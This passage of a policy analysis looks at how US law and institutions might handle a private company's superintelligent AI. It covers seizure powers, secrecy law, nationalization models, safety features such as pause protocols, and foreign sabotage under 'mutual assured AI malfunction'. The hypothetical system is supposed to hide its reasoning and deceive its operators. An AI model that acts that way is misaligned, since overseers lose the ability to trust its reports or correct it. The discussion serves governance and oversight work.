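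The Fifth Amendment also requires due process, usually notice and a chance to respond before the government acts. Lin found no urgency that excused the Pentagon from giving Anthropic a hearing first, while the D.C. Circuit accepted a hearing held afterwards. Officials in the test case could make a much stronger argument for acting before a hearing if they had evidence of immediate danger.

### The first week

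Officials could take several useful steps in the first few days, but most of the steps that would control the system are legally doubtful. The timings in the table are guesses at how quickly officials might escalate.

| Day | Step | Likely legal position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ask the company to pause the system and admit examiners | Lawful, but the company may refuse |
| 1–2 | Place a priority order for its existing products | Lawful if Title I is in force |
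| 2–3 | Exclude its products from sensitive military systems | Probably lawful under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, if officials can show a risk to those systems |
| 2–4 | Order it to give the government access to the system | Doubtful, because the company does not sell it |
| 2–4 | Order it to stop running the system under the allocation power | Doubtful and almost untested |
| 3–5 | Block its foreign dealings under emergency economic powers | Doubtful, but stronger if a foreign state has tried to steal the weights |
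| 3–5 | Disconnect its data centres under section 706 | Doubtful, and unlawful without a proclamation of war or a threat of war |
| 4–7 | Forbid all military contractors from doing any business with it | Unlawful under Lin's reasoning |
| 4–7 | Seize the servers or weights without a statute or warrant | Almost certainly unlawful while nobody faces immediate harm |
| 4–7 | Make engineers keep working after they resign | Unlawful, because the Thirteenth Amendment forbids forced labour |

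Police may enter a building without a warrant when they need to prevent imminent serious harm. If the system began attacking a power grid, a judge would probably let agents disconnect the machines under this exception. The exception would end with the emergency, so it would not let officials keep the system or study it for months.

A court could intervene in the first week, but that isn't certain. Rozenshtein expects a company that receives a Defense Production Act order to comply under protest and ask for a temporary restraining order, which judges can sometimes grant within days. Lin's first injunction came 17 days after Anthropic sued. In Washington, Anthropic waited 200 days for a decision, after the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation in the meantime. The judges gave great weight to the "active military conflict" then under way and saw only a "relatively contained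 risk of financial harm to a single private company" against it. In 1952, the day after the steel seizure began, a judge refused to stop it, and the Supreme Court ruled 55 days after Truman's order.

Court delays would matter more here than they did in the steel case. Truman could return the mills in much the same condition, but if agents copied the weights before a judge ruled against them, the government could return every server and nobody could be sure it had deleted every copy. A judge who blocked a shutdown for two weeks while considering the law could also do lasting harm if officials were right about the danger.

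## Could the government make a private AI system secret?

Officials who could not lawfully seize the system might still try to stop anyone from learning how it works. But the government made or paid for most of the secrets it keeps, and it has no general power to classify what a private company discovers with its own money. Two laws, one on nuclear energy and one on patents, do apply to private ideas, but neither would cover most of what matters in the test case.

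### What officials can classify

The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the rules for almost all secrets outside the nuclear field. It still did so in August 2026, according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), a notice from ISOO, the office that supervises classification. An authorised official can mark information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret only if the official can describe how its disclosure would foreseeably damage national security. The information must also fall into one of eight subject categories and be owned by, controlled by, or produced by or for the government.

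The system would easily meet the first two requirements, since the categories include scientific and technological matters related to national security. Ownership is the main obstacle, because the company trained the system for its own purposes, on its own or rented computers.

The order doesn't define "control", the vaguest part of the test. A government lawyer might argue that officials control a model once they can restrict its export. But President Clinton's 1995 order, which this one replaced, defined control as the originating agency's authority to regulate access, so the word probably refers to material that began inside the government. Similarly, the government's security manual for contractors has stated that officials could classify a company's independent work only if it incorporated classified information the company had received, or if the government first acquired a proprietary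 interest in it.

A president could remove the ownership test by amending the order, but this would achieve little on its own. The order's penalties, such as suspension or loss of a security clearance, apply to officials, contractors, licensees and grantees. Prison sentences come from statutes such as the Espionage Act, which courts have generally applied to defence information that the government itself kept closely held. Mark and Scher (*Governing AI R&D*, 2025) find no standing authority to classify AI research and conclude that Congress would have to create it. They favour restricting dangerous AI, so they had no obvious reason to understate the government's powers.

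### Contracts, joint testing and funding

Buying access to a commercial model does not make it a model produced for the government. But if the Pentagon paid for a military version, officials could classify that version, and they would certainly do so if the company trained it on secret data. Under a classified contract, the company agrees in advance which parts of the work are secret. A contract for a new version would not cover the existing weights, however. The two versions would be hard to keep separate, because they might differ by only a few weeks of training, and anyone who understood the first would understand most of the second.

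A contractor can also start the process itself. If it produces information that it believes needs classifying, it must protect the information and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. A company worried about spies might welcome classification, but the agency would still have to apply the ownership test.

Joint testing would let officials classify their own findings about the system, as they already do with the cyber benchmark. The classification order would probably still not cover the weights, because the White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) subjects early access to confidentiality, intellectual-property and nondisclosure requirements, which imply that the model still belongs to the developer. A copy on the NSA's computers would be a harder case, since the agency would have physical control of a model it did not own.

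Classified findings could also be hard for the company to act on. Suppose the NSA found that the system hides its reasoning from its operators, and told two employees with clearances. Those employees could not simply tell the engineers who would have to fix the problem, unless the engineers had clearances too.

Government funding alone would not settle whether officials could make the system secret either. President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189, of 1985, favours keeping federally funded basic research open and directs agencies to classify research they need to control. In the test case, the company used private money, so officials could not even cite a grant.

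### Nuclear information

The Atomic Energy Act is the main exception to the ownership test. It creates a category called Restricted Data, which covers all data on designing, making or using atomic weapons, producing nuclear material, or generating energy from that material, unless the government has removed the data from the category. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment of its creation, even if a private citizen works it out from published physics.

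A superintelligent system could probably work out how to design a nuclear weapon. On the usual reading of the Atomic Energy Act, the design would be Restricted Data as soon as the system produced it, although no court has considered whether the act covers information that no human wrote. The company would then have nuclear secrets on commercial computers, and officials would have a strong legal reason to get involved.

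Officials could argue more ambitiously that the weights themselves are Restricted Data, because anyone who has them can extract the design. This seems weak, since the same reasoning would apply to a good physicist's memory. A judge might take it more seriously if the system reliably produced workable designs. Officials have no better argument under current law for treating a private model as secret from the moment it is created.

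Mark and Scher suggest the act as a precedent for a law on AI research. Congress would have trouble copying its definition, though, because plutonium has few uses, while a better way to train a superintelligent system might also improve translation software and drug discovery. Compliance would also be harder to check. Building a bomb takes scarce material as well as knowledge, but the computers needed to use an AI secret are sold around the world, even if a very large cluster is expensive.

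### Secrecy orders on patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers a much wider range of technology, but only when somebody applies for a patent. Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, the patent office shows potentially sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency decides that publication would harm national security, the office must issue a secrecy order, even if the government has no stake in the invention. An order lasts a year and can be renewed indefinitely, but orders in force during a war or declared national emergency last longer. Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951* puts the maximum penalty for wilful disclosure at two years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

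The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* counts 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of September 2024. Agencies had obtained 356 new ones in the preceding year, nearly three times as many as the year before. Most orders concern work with some government connection. Over five years, only 76 of 674 new orders applied to private inventors, and none did in the final year. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) notes that the government has not released its current criteria, so outsiders cannot tell how readily agencies would apply them to AI.

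A company that files no patent application never enters this process. The company in the test case would have good reason not to file. An application must explain an invention well enough for other specialists to reproduce it, and the company can protect its method as a trade secret instead. The weights would make a poor subject for a patent because they are a set of numbers rather than a method. Federal courts accept only humans as inventors, so the company might be unable to patent anything the system invented alone.

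Even if the company did file a patent application, a secrecy order would restrict disclosure more than use. Standard orders forbid telling anyone who did not already know of the invention, including the applicant's own employees. The original team could keep running the system, but the company could not tell a new safety researcher about it without permission.

Inventors can ask for compensation, but they have trouble proving what they would have earned from an invention they could not show to anyone. Two inventors who sued the Air Force settled for $63,000 in 2015, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*. An AI company's claim could be many thousands of times larger, which might make an agency hesitate to impose secrecy.

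### The hydrogen bomb article

The government has tested its power over privately produced nuclear information in court only once. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a left-wing magazine, planned to publish an article by the journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had worked out the design from public sources, without access to secret documents. The Department of Energy argued that the article was Restricted Data, and in March Judge Robert Warren temporarily forbade its publication.

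Eight years earlier, the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren treated his case differently, partly because the Atomic Energy Act specifically authorised injunctions, while no such law had covered the Pentagon Papers, and partly because he thought the danger was far greater. If officials tried to block publication of a paper on AI today, they might persuade a judge that the danger was comparable to that of a hydrogen bomb, but they would have no equivalent statute.

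Warren's order lasted about six months. Another newspaper then printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case before an appeals court could rule. The suit had also suggested to readers around the world that Morland was roughly right. Officials who sued to suppress an AI method could inadvertently confirm that it worked.

An AI company's leaders could also miss closed hearings in their own case. Morland and the editors missed theirs because they refused security clearances, which would have limited what they could write. Their lawyers attended but could not tell their clients what they had heard. A chief executive who wanted to speak publicly about the system would face a similar choice.

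### What happened with cryptography

Cryptography may be a closer precedent than nuclear physics, because it consists of mathematics and software that academics and companies develop outside government. In 1978, at the NSA's request, the patent office issued secrecy orders on a cipher device by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, and on a voice scrambler by a group of private inventors in Seattle. The inventors complained publicly, and the government withdrew both orders within months. Congress later held hearings titled "The Government's Classification of Private Ideas".

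The NSA then tried persuasion. In 1981 a study group that included academics and an NSA lawyer recommended that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the agency before publication. Researchers could ignore the agency's advice, and it objected to few papers. Voluntary review worked tolerably well for catching an occasional dangerous detail, but it did not stop strong cryptography from spreading. Today's voluntary reviews of AI models are similar, although AI companies have much more money at stake than mathematicians publishing papers.

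By the 1990s the dispute had moved to exports. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged rules that required him to get an arms export licence before publishing his encryption program online. A district judge ruled in 1996 that source code, the form in which people write and read programs, was speech. A federal appeals panel agreed in 1999 that the licensing rules were unconstitutional. The full court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, so it is not a binding precedent, and the government loosened the rules before the rehearing could happen.

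Other courts took a middle position. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), an appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code but that judges should also consider what the code does. A year later, another court upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, citing the program's practical effect. Officials would rely heavily on both rulings if they tried to restrict a model.

### Code, weights and papers

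Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model but not its weights. Engineers read, discuss and teach algorithms, but they don't discuss a model's trillions of weights individually. In the 1990s, supporters of the encryption program PGP exported its source code as a printed book, which volunteers abroad scanned back into a computer. Printing the two trillion one-byte weights of a large model, at two characters per weight and 5,000 characters per page, would take about 800 million pages, and readers would learn little from them.

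A company could reply that the weights exist to produce language, so restricting them restricts what users can say and read. This argument has some force against a rule about which opinions a model's output may contain, but it is much weaker against a rule that keeps the weights on a guarded server, especially if the company also wants to keep them there.

Research papers have the strongest protection. A ban on publishing one would be a prior restraint, which forbids speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Courts presume such bans are unconstitutional. Under the test that grew out of the Pentagon Papers case, officials would have to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to the nation or its people.

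In September 2025, Mark and Scher doubted that the government could meet this test for AI because nobody had yet seen the destruction it feared. Officials now have better evidence, including the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, but that attack shows what agents can do when a company runs them carelessly, not that printing a particular training method would cause a disaster. The government's case would be strongest against a complete set of instructions that others could use within days. It would be weakest against an employee's warning that the system exists and may be deceiving its operators, because the warning would give rivals little technical help.

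Secrecy orders raise similar questions, but courts have had few chances to answer them. The Federation of American Scientists (2013) judged that orders on private inventors might be particularly vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, but knew of no such challenge that had reached a court. People who sign a government secrecy agreement have much less protection. One former CIA officer published a book without submitting it for the review he had promised. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take his profits, even though the government did not claim the book contained classified information.

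### Would secrecy help?

The best-known argument for scientific secrecy comes from early 1940, before the Manhattan Project began. The physicist Leo Szilard and colleagues in America withheld a finding that pure graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made their own measurements, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Mark and Scher cite a history that concludes the German programme might have gone quite differently had its scientists seen the American result. Secrecy may have helped, but its success also depended on the German scientists' mistake. However, the historian Mark Walker has argued that German officials knew purer graphite might work and rejected it partly because of the cost.

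Making a system secret might not stop rivals from discovering the same methods independently. British government mathematicians developed the main ideas of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a key, between 1970 and 1974. The government kept the work secret until 1997, but American academics had rediscovered and published the ideas by 1977. AI developers read the same papers, hire one another's staff and are often only months apart, so rivals would probably match a secret training method sooner than the academics matched the British work. Even so, a lead of a few months could be valuable in the test case.

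Secrecy also has drawbacks. The economist Daniel Gross studied about 11,000 secrecy orders from the Second World War and found that they seem to have kept sensitive technology out of public view, but also hindered commercial use and later invention. In the test case, the most serious loss would be scrutiny by outsiders such as university scientists, rival companies and Britain's AI Security Institute. The public would also have no say in risks it didn't know about. Allies might build their own systems. Britain tested its own atomic bomb in 1952, after the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended the two countries' wartime cooperation.

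Secrecy does much more harm for some kinds of information than for others. Keeping the weights secret is clearly worthwhile, because a thief could use them at once and outside scientists can study the system under supervision without taking a copy. The case for keeping the training method secret is less clear. Evidence that the system deceives its operators should reach other developers quickly, since they may be about to build a system with the same fault.

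Formal classification could be a clumsy way to protect even the weights. Foreign citizens generally cannot get security clearances, commercial data centres are not normally approved for Top Secret work, and Anthropic waited 18 months for its facility clearance. Unless officials granted quick exceptions, classifying the weights could halt work on the system, including safety work. Some officials might want to stop the work, but they would be using secrecy law in place of a power to order a shutdown.

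### The first day

On the day officials learn of the system, they could classify most of what the government knows about it, but very little of what the company knows.

| Information | Could officials make it secret that day? |
|---|---|
| The government's tests, intelligence and plans | Yes, if disclosure would damage national security |
| Nuclear weapon designs that the system produces | Already secret, on the usual reading of the Atomic Energy Act |
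| A copy of the weights lent to an agency | Uncertain, because the company would still own them |
| The company's own weights, methods and test results | No, unless the government acquires an interest in them or they contain classified information |
| An invention in a patent application | Yes, through a secrecy order, once a defence agency has reviewed it |
| The company's knowledge that the system exists | No |

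To go further without the company's consent, officials would need a new law. Congress would have to define what AI information the law covered, choose an agency to make the decisions, and give companies and researchers a quick way to challenge them. A law limited to the weights of models above some level of danger would have a fairly good chance of surviving in court, but one that made all superintelligence research secret from the moment it was created probably would not. Passing either law would take at least weeks, and foreign governments would learn roughly what had happened from a public debate in Congress.

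Officials would therefore probably first ask the company to keep the system secret. The company might agree, since it wants to keep its method from competitors, and might sign a classified contract covering its future work with the government. The June 2026 deal over Fable showed that much can stay private without classification.

The company's employees would be harder to silence. By the first day, some have worked with the system for weeks and know roughly how the company trained it and which ideas failed. Their confidentiality agreements protect the company's trade secrets, and stealing those secrets is a federal crime. But the government could require employees to sign its own secrecy agreement only as a condition of seeing classified material. California also does not enforce most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. An engineer who joined a rival could not lawfully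 take the weights or the company's documents, but would still remember which approach had worked.

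## Should the state take over, become a partner or only regulate?

Emergency orders and secrecy agreements might be enough for the first few weeks, but someone would then have to decide who controls the system in the long run. People have proposed a state-led project, growing state control over a company that stays private, a public shareholding, and private ownership with regulation. The proposals differ on who would hold the weights, direct the work, pay for it and be able to stop it. Congress could authorize any of them by law, so the main disagreement is about which would work.

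### A state-led project

*IV. The Project*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, is the best-known forecast of a government takeover. Aschenbrenner expected some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and superintelligence by 2030. He thought the leading labs would probably merge, more or less voluntarily, into a joint venture with cloud companies and the government. The Pentagon would deal with this venture much as it deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site, the government would guard the data centres that held the weights, and Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power. Officials would decide whether to delay the next model.

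Aschenbrenner calls his main claim "descriptive", but he also argues for the project as the best of several bad options. He thinks a company probably can't keep the weights from China on its own, that no chief executive should have sole command of something so powerful, and that competing companies would struggle to slow down when safety tests gave ambiguous results. He admits that the government would be late and clumsy. Before the Manhattan Project, officials gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000 for his research, and for months an American committee ignored a British report that a bomb was feasible.

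His forecast could still come true, but in early December 2026 the leading labs were still competitors. He had expected a frightening demonstration, such as AI hacking critical systems on its own, to push Washington towards the project. OpenAI's agents came fairly close to that in July, and the federal government responded mainly by asking questions.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), from the consultancy Gladstone AI, offers the most detailed design and draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists. Under its plan, the Energy Department would supervise the project because the department has experience with supercomputers, security and nuclear non-proliferation. The labs would do the research and run daily operations, since most of the energy, defence and security specialists doubted that officials could.

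Money is another reason to keep the companies involved. The largest cloud companies were expected to spend about $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to nearly 20% of federal discretionary spending. In the government project Harris and Harris describe, investors would keep funding more capable models in return for profits from those that could be sold safely. The government would pay for security, oversight and research on controlling the system. The project would need the power to halt after a serious security breach, or if the system looked too hard to control. Harris and Harris mostly describe how to run such a project well, and many of their security measures would apply even if the government never started one.

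### Control without ownership

Under soft nationalization, the company would keep the weights, its investors would keep funding it, and its executives would direct the work within limits that officials gradually tightened. Officials might start with regular briefings, then place inspectors at the company, vet its customers and eventually require their approval for each large training run. They could stop the system only if the company had agreed or Congress had given them the power.

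People who use the term often predict this outcome rather than recommend it. Buying or seizing companies worth trillions of dollars would be expensive and start years of litigation, while officials could get much of what they want through contracts and pressure. The essay *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* describes how this might begin quietly, with a couple of officials visiting each leading lab, asking to follow its progress, and mentioning what a circus it would be if Congress or the president got involved.

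Anthropic's June 2026 deal with the government over Fable was arguably a step toward this approach. The approach appeals mainly because officials can adjust each measure as they learn more. But the measures can accumulate through private deals without Congress voting on the overall arrangement.

### A public shareholding

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the largest AI companies. His bill, announced on 18 June 2026 (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*), would impose a one-time tax, payable in shares, on AI companies with annual sales above $200 million (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). The fund would pay dividends to taxpayers and support services such as health care and housing. Supporters argue that the public helped create the technology, because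 companies trained their models on billions of books, songs, photographs and conversations (*American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary*).

Under 50 percent public ownership, the company would still hold the weights and its managers would direct the work, but existing shareholders would give up half the company. Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50 percent public ownership of US AI firms* describes a seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, that would vote the public's shares. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block any proposal that needed a majority, but it would need at least one private shareholder's support to pass its own.

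Roll Call said the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats won both houses in November, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* by the law firm WilmerHale. But Sanders would have to reintroduce the bill in the new Congress, and the president could veto it.

President Trump has supported the general idea of a government stake, telling reporters on 5 June that the public could have "a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, 2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman had already been pitching one in private. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*, puts the proposed share at 5%. Wang (2026), in *OpenAI's 5% stake pitch pulls AI deeper into Washington*, says OpenAI hoped to ease political pressure over the risks of its models and who profits from them. At a valuation of $1.4 trillion,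 5% of OpenAI would be worth $70 billion but carry few votes. Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake by early July, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

David Sacks objected that nationalizing AI would speed up a fusion of corporations and government that could end in Chinese-style social control. Lichtenberg argued that taxpayers might be bailing out an unprofitable company, since OpenAI's internal documents projected losses of $44 billion between 2023 and 2029. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, warned other executives that the momentum was with people who want to nationalize the labs.

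A government shareholding mainly affects who profits from AI. In the test case, its most useful feature might be a public representative on the board, who could learn of the system before any security agency did. But a government that owned half the company would lose money if it kept the system off the market, so it would have a conflict of interest as a regulator.

### Private ownership under rules

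The philosopher Nick Bostrom prefers to keep AI companies private. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes letting people and governments everywhere, including America's rivals, buy shares in one or more of them. The company would hold the model weights, its managers would direct the work and its shareholders would fund it. The US government could still block a product, vet staff or shut down development until the company met safety standards, but it would promise not to nationalize the company or impose punitive taxes on it.

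Bostrom argues that property law is older and better tested than any institution that governments might invent for AGI. Rivals who owned shares would also have less reason to race or sabotage the company. He also argues that shareholding would distribute ownership more fairly than a national project, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and approaches 1 when one person owns everything. If all Americans, about 4.2% of humanity, owned a national project equally and nobody else had a share, the coefficient would be about 0.96. For world share ownership, he estimates 0.90 to 0.92. The gap is small, though, and most of the world's poor would have little say under either arrangement.

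To discourage the US government from seizing the company, Bostrom suggests spreading data centres across several countries and perhaps letting a group of foreign governments jointly switch off American ones. In the test case, data centres abroad would give spies more places to steal the weights and make a shutdown harder to enforce. Bostrom also expects ordinary regulation to be too slow for a rapid advance, so he allows for government representatives inside the company or even a public-private partnership. He designed his governance model mainly for the period before full superintelligence, which the company in the test case has already passed.

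### Is one project safer than several?

The simplest argument for a single project is that each extra developer adds another chance of disaster. Suppose each developer of a superintelligent system had a 5% chance of losing control of it. If the risks were independent, the chance that at least one of four developers would lose control would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. Four companies that used similar training methods would probably share some faults, so the combined risk would be lower than that. A merged project could also be more reckless than the companies it replaced.

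*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), published by the nonprofit Forethought, accepts that a merger would reduce racing between Western companies, but argues that regulation could also reduce it to some extent. Competitors also scrutinise one another's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. A single project would have no rival with the expertise to expose its abuses and little commercial need to share its best models. It would also work more closely with the president than any one of several companies could.

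Their best guess is that centralizing is "probably net bad" because of this concentration of power, but they are very uncertain. They doubt that a project with enormous power would keep obeying the limits Congress set. They put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. Someone who thought that catastrophe much more likely could accept their other arguments and still want one project.

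In the test case, merging would be harder to justify on security grounds, because it would reveal the system to hundreds of people at rival companies who currently know nothing about it. But if officials left the rivals alone, the company would still feel pressure to use the system before the rivals caught up.

### Could only a state protect the weights?

Harris and Harris claim that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. Much of their evidence comes from anonymous interviews, and they redacted parts of the report, so outsiders can't check the extent of the penetration. They also found that an attack costing about $20,000 could disable a multibillion-dollar data centre for six months.

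The case for government help with security is strong. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites RAND research that found it may be impossible to keep weights from a determined state without that help. But the government can help without taking over. The fix for the $20,000 attack costs a few hundred thousand dollars, and a regulator could order it. Forethought's researchers think the government could provide or require strong security at several companies, and that a single national project would attract earlier and more serious attacks. Soviet spies got the design of the plutonium bomb from the Manhattan Project even though the Army ran it.

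Some defences, such as intelligence about an approaching attack, have to come from the state, but a company could accept these and still keep its model weights. A takeover would add the most protection if the company refused to cooperate or could not afford to rebuild its data centres in time.

### Could officials run the lab?

*Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* (2026), by a former technical worker at a frontier lab writing as jhallard, argues that coercion could destroy what the government wanted to control. Much of a lab's knowledge is in its researchers' heads, and even they often can't explain why a training run succeeded. Officials who replaced the lab's board still couldn't make those researchers care about the work. Meta hired top researchers with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars and still had not rejoined the leaders.

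jhallard imagines the government forcing a company to retrain its model against the staff's wishes. People stop working late, and a few senior researchers leave. Investors begin to worry about political risk, so the company can't pay for the computers it has ordered. The government rescues it in return for board seats and more classified work, and security clearances then divide the staff. In the end, officials control a company that has fallen behind.

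Anthropic's experience since then is mildly reassuring. Despite its clashes with the Pentagon and the Commerce Department, investors valued it at about $1.75 trillion on its first day of public trading, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). This is only a partial test, because the government never forced Anthropic's researchers to retrain a model.

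The argument also weakens as AI takes over research. jhallard points out that a lab run by 15 executives and automated researchers would be much easier to control than one that depends on 200 people who could leave. The government might therefore gain control by waiting, which jhallard calls "nationalization by patience". The system in the test case already designs the company's next models, so the staff may have lost much of this bargaining power. But they still know its odd behaviour better than anyone else. If officials drove them out, the government would have to rely on the system's own explanations, which might be deceptive.

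### Would state control speed up an arms race?

Harris and Harris accept that a national project would provoke China. The project would use too much electricity to hide, so they expect Beijing to accelerate its own work and try to sabotage the American effort. They would also build offensive operations into the project from the start, including some to slow Chinese AI. They think a private company close to superintelligence would provoke a similar response, and that a race is already under way. They cite a Chinese plan of January 2025 to invest one trillion yuan in AI, worth about $275 billion after adjusting for lower Chinese prices.

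Forethought's researchers are less sure that the project would help America. Pooling computers could increase America's lead and give it time to pause for safety work. But China might pool its own computers, and an American president who had justified the project as a way to beat China would find it hard to pause. Similarly, RAND's Two Moonshots players often recommended more investment once they heard about a large Chinese programme.

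In the test case, China would probably react more to the system's abilities than to who owned it. The sabotage that Harris and Harris want to include would provoke China more than a change of ownership would, and the government could take over the company without the sabotage.

The AI Futures Project sorts possible strategies by how much governments are involved. Nick Marsh described them in a guest post, *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, with which most of the group's staff tentatively agreed:

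- **Plan A:** The United States, China and perhaps others agree to slow down and verify that everyone complies, for example by tracking AI chips.
- **Plan B:** The US government builds a lead of at least a year without a strong agreement, then spends that lead on safety research. It coordinates willing developers and sabotages uncooperative ones, such as China's.
- **Plan C:** Companies lead with little government involvement. At least one worries about safety and gathers enough computing power to slow down later.
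- **Plan D:** Companies race, the leader is not worried, and only a handful of its employees work on the risks.

Marsh recommends Plan A, and thinks it would carry roughly half of Plan B's risk of a takeover by AI or by a small group of people. But in 2025 Marsh predicted that Plan A was the least likely to happen and Plans C and D the most likely. The US government has become much more involved since then, but not in the organised way that Plan B requires. The company in the test case starts in Plan C or D, and officials who discovered the system could easily drift into Plan B because they can begin it without asking the Chinese government.

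### Seven safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralize AGI development, but asks how to make such a project less dangerous. The project would keep checking how hard the system is to control, stay willing to abandon the race, and plan early for what happens after it succeeds. Its seven safety features are:

- **Information escalation:** Technical staff report at regular intervals, after large increases in computing power, and whenever a model shows a listed ability. They also have an emergency channel and a protected way to dissent.
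- **Pause protocols:** Both staff and leaders can call an emergency halt. Work moves to the next stage only after the team has made a positive case that it is safe.
- **Board oversight:** Congress gives a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or reject new models and wider permissions for existing ones.
- **Audit and risk monitoring:** Internal auditors check how the project manages risk, and a separate team estimates the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint.
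- **A geopolitics division:** Specialists follow rivals' progress and prepare for events such as theft of the weights, a military threat or a power grab inside the project.
- **A verification project:** Engineers develop ways to check compliance with an international agreement, perhaps through controls built into chips.
- **An automated research plan:** The board sets limits on what AI researchers may do without people, and supervision increases as they speed up the work.

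The emergency channel has a good precedent in the system for urgent warnings that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959. Within a year, it cut the time warnings took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one, whereas the delay in the test case has already lasted weeks.

Most of these features would be just as useful in a private company, although Congress would have to pass a law to give a board legal power over the company's models. Forethought's researchers similarly think that the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. A company with a strong outside board and a tested way to pause could be safer than a national project that answered only to the president.

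### How the forms compare in the test case

The entries below are judgements about how each arrangement would probably work if officials had just learned of the system.

| Form | Speed | Security | Safety | Concentration of power | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-led project | Months to set up, though officials could order a pause sooner | Strongest protection, but the most tempting target | Can afford to pause, but may feel pressure to beat China | Highest, especially if rivals merge into it | Low, because the government would keep its copies and knowledge |
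| Soft nationalization | Days or weeks if the company cooperates | Good if security agencies help | Depends on whether inspectors can order a halt | High, and hard for outsiders to see | Moderate, because officials can withdraw measures one at a time |
| Public shareholding | Months or years | Little direct change | Weak without a veto, and the owner profits from release | Depends on who votes the public's shares | Moderate, because the government can sell its shares |
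| Private ownership under rules | Fast if the rules already exist, slow if Congress must write them | Depends on the standards and their enforcement | Depends on the regulator's expertise and power to stop the system | High inside the company, with the state as a check | High, because Congress can tighten or repeal the rules |

Soft nationalization is probably the best option for the first few weeks, if the company agrees to admit inspectors and let them order a halt. Officials could strengthen security without moving the staff, and could still take over later if the company broke its promises. If the company refused these terms, officials would have only the doubtful legal powers they had on the first day, and a law authorizing a takeover would become much more attractive.

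Congress could make such a law easier to undo by setting an end date. In 1918 it limited federal control of the railways to 21 months after the war formally ended, and the government returned them on time. But a superintelligent system would be far more useful than the railways to a government that wanted to stay in power, so Congress would need some way to enforce the date against the people using the system.

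## How would other governments react?

A foreign government that learned of the system would not know who controlled it. If the US government controlled it, the system might be a weapon. If the company did, a chief executive with no diplomatic obligations might hold more power than most states. If nobody did, every country would be in danger, including the United States. In the test case, the US government could do little to calm these fears because it does not know that the system exists. If Chinese spies found the system first and China demanded an explanation, American officials would truthfully deny knowing about it, and the Chinese government would probably assume they were lying.

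Beijing might also react more calmly. In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the RAND political scientist Karl Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders may doubt the US government's ability to control and use AGI built by a private lab. They may also be content to let the Americans build it first and then copy the results. If they hope to steal the system, they have a good reason not to bomb it.

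### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known theory of how rivals would respond comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, published by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang in March 2025. They argue that any major power would sabotage a rival's AI project before the rival could turn its lead into permanent dominance, and that if every power expected this, none would try to gain such dominance. They call this arrangement "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side would start a nuclear war because both would be destroyed.

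They expect a rival to start with quiet measures and escalate only if those fail. The last column of the table gives a judgement about the test case.

| Step | What a rival might do | Likely effect in the test case |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Recruit staff or break into the company's computers | Could reveal the system before Washington knows of it |
| Covert sabotage | Corrupt training data, or have an insider tamper with the weights | Could slow work on successors, but backups of the finished system would survive |
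| Open cyberattack | Disable a data centre's cooling or power supply | Could stop the system for days or weeks |
| Physical attack | Hit data centres with missiles or drones | Could stop it for months if no copy is running elsewhere |
| Wider hostilities | Threaten or attack targets unrelated to AI | Could force negotiations or start a war |

The rival's choice at each step can be written as an inequality. Let *L* be the loss it would suffer if the project ended in American domination or an uncontrolled system, and *p* the probability of that outcome if it waits. Let *q* be the share of the risk that an attack would remove, and *C* the expected cost of attacking, including retaliation. Waiting has an expected loss of *pL*. Attacking costs *C* and leaves a remaining risk of (1 − *q*)*pL*. The rival should therefore attack if

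*C* < *q* × *p* × *L*

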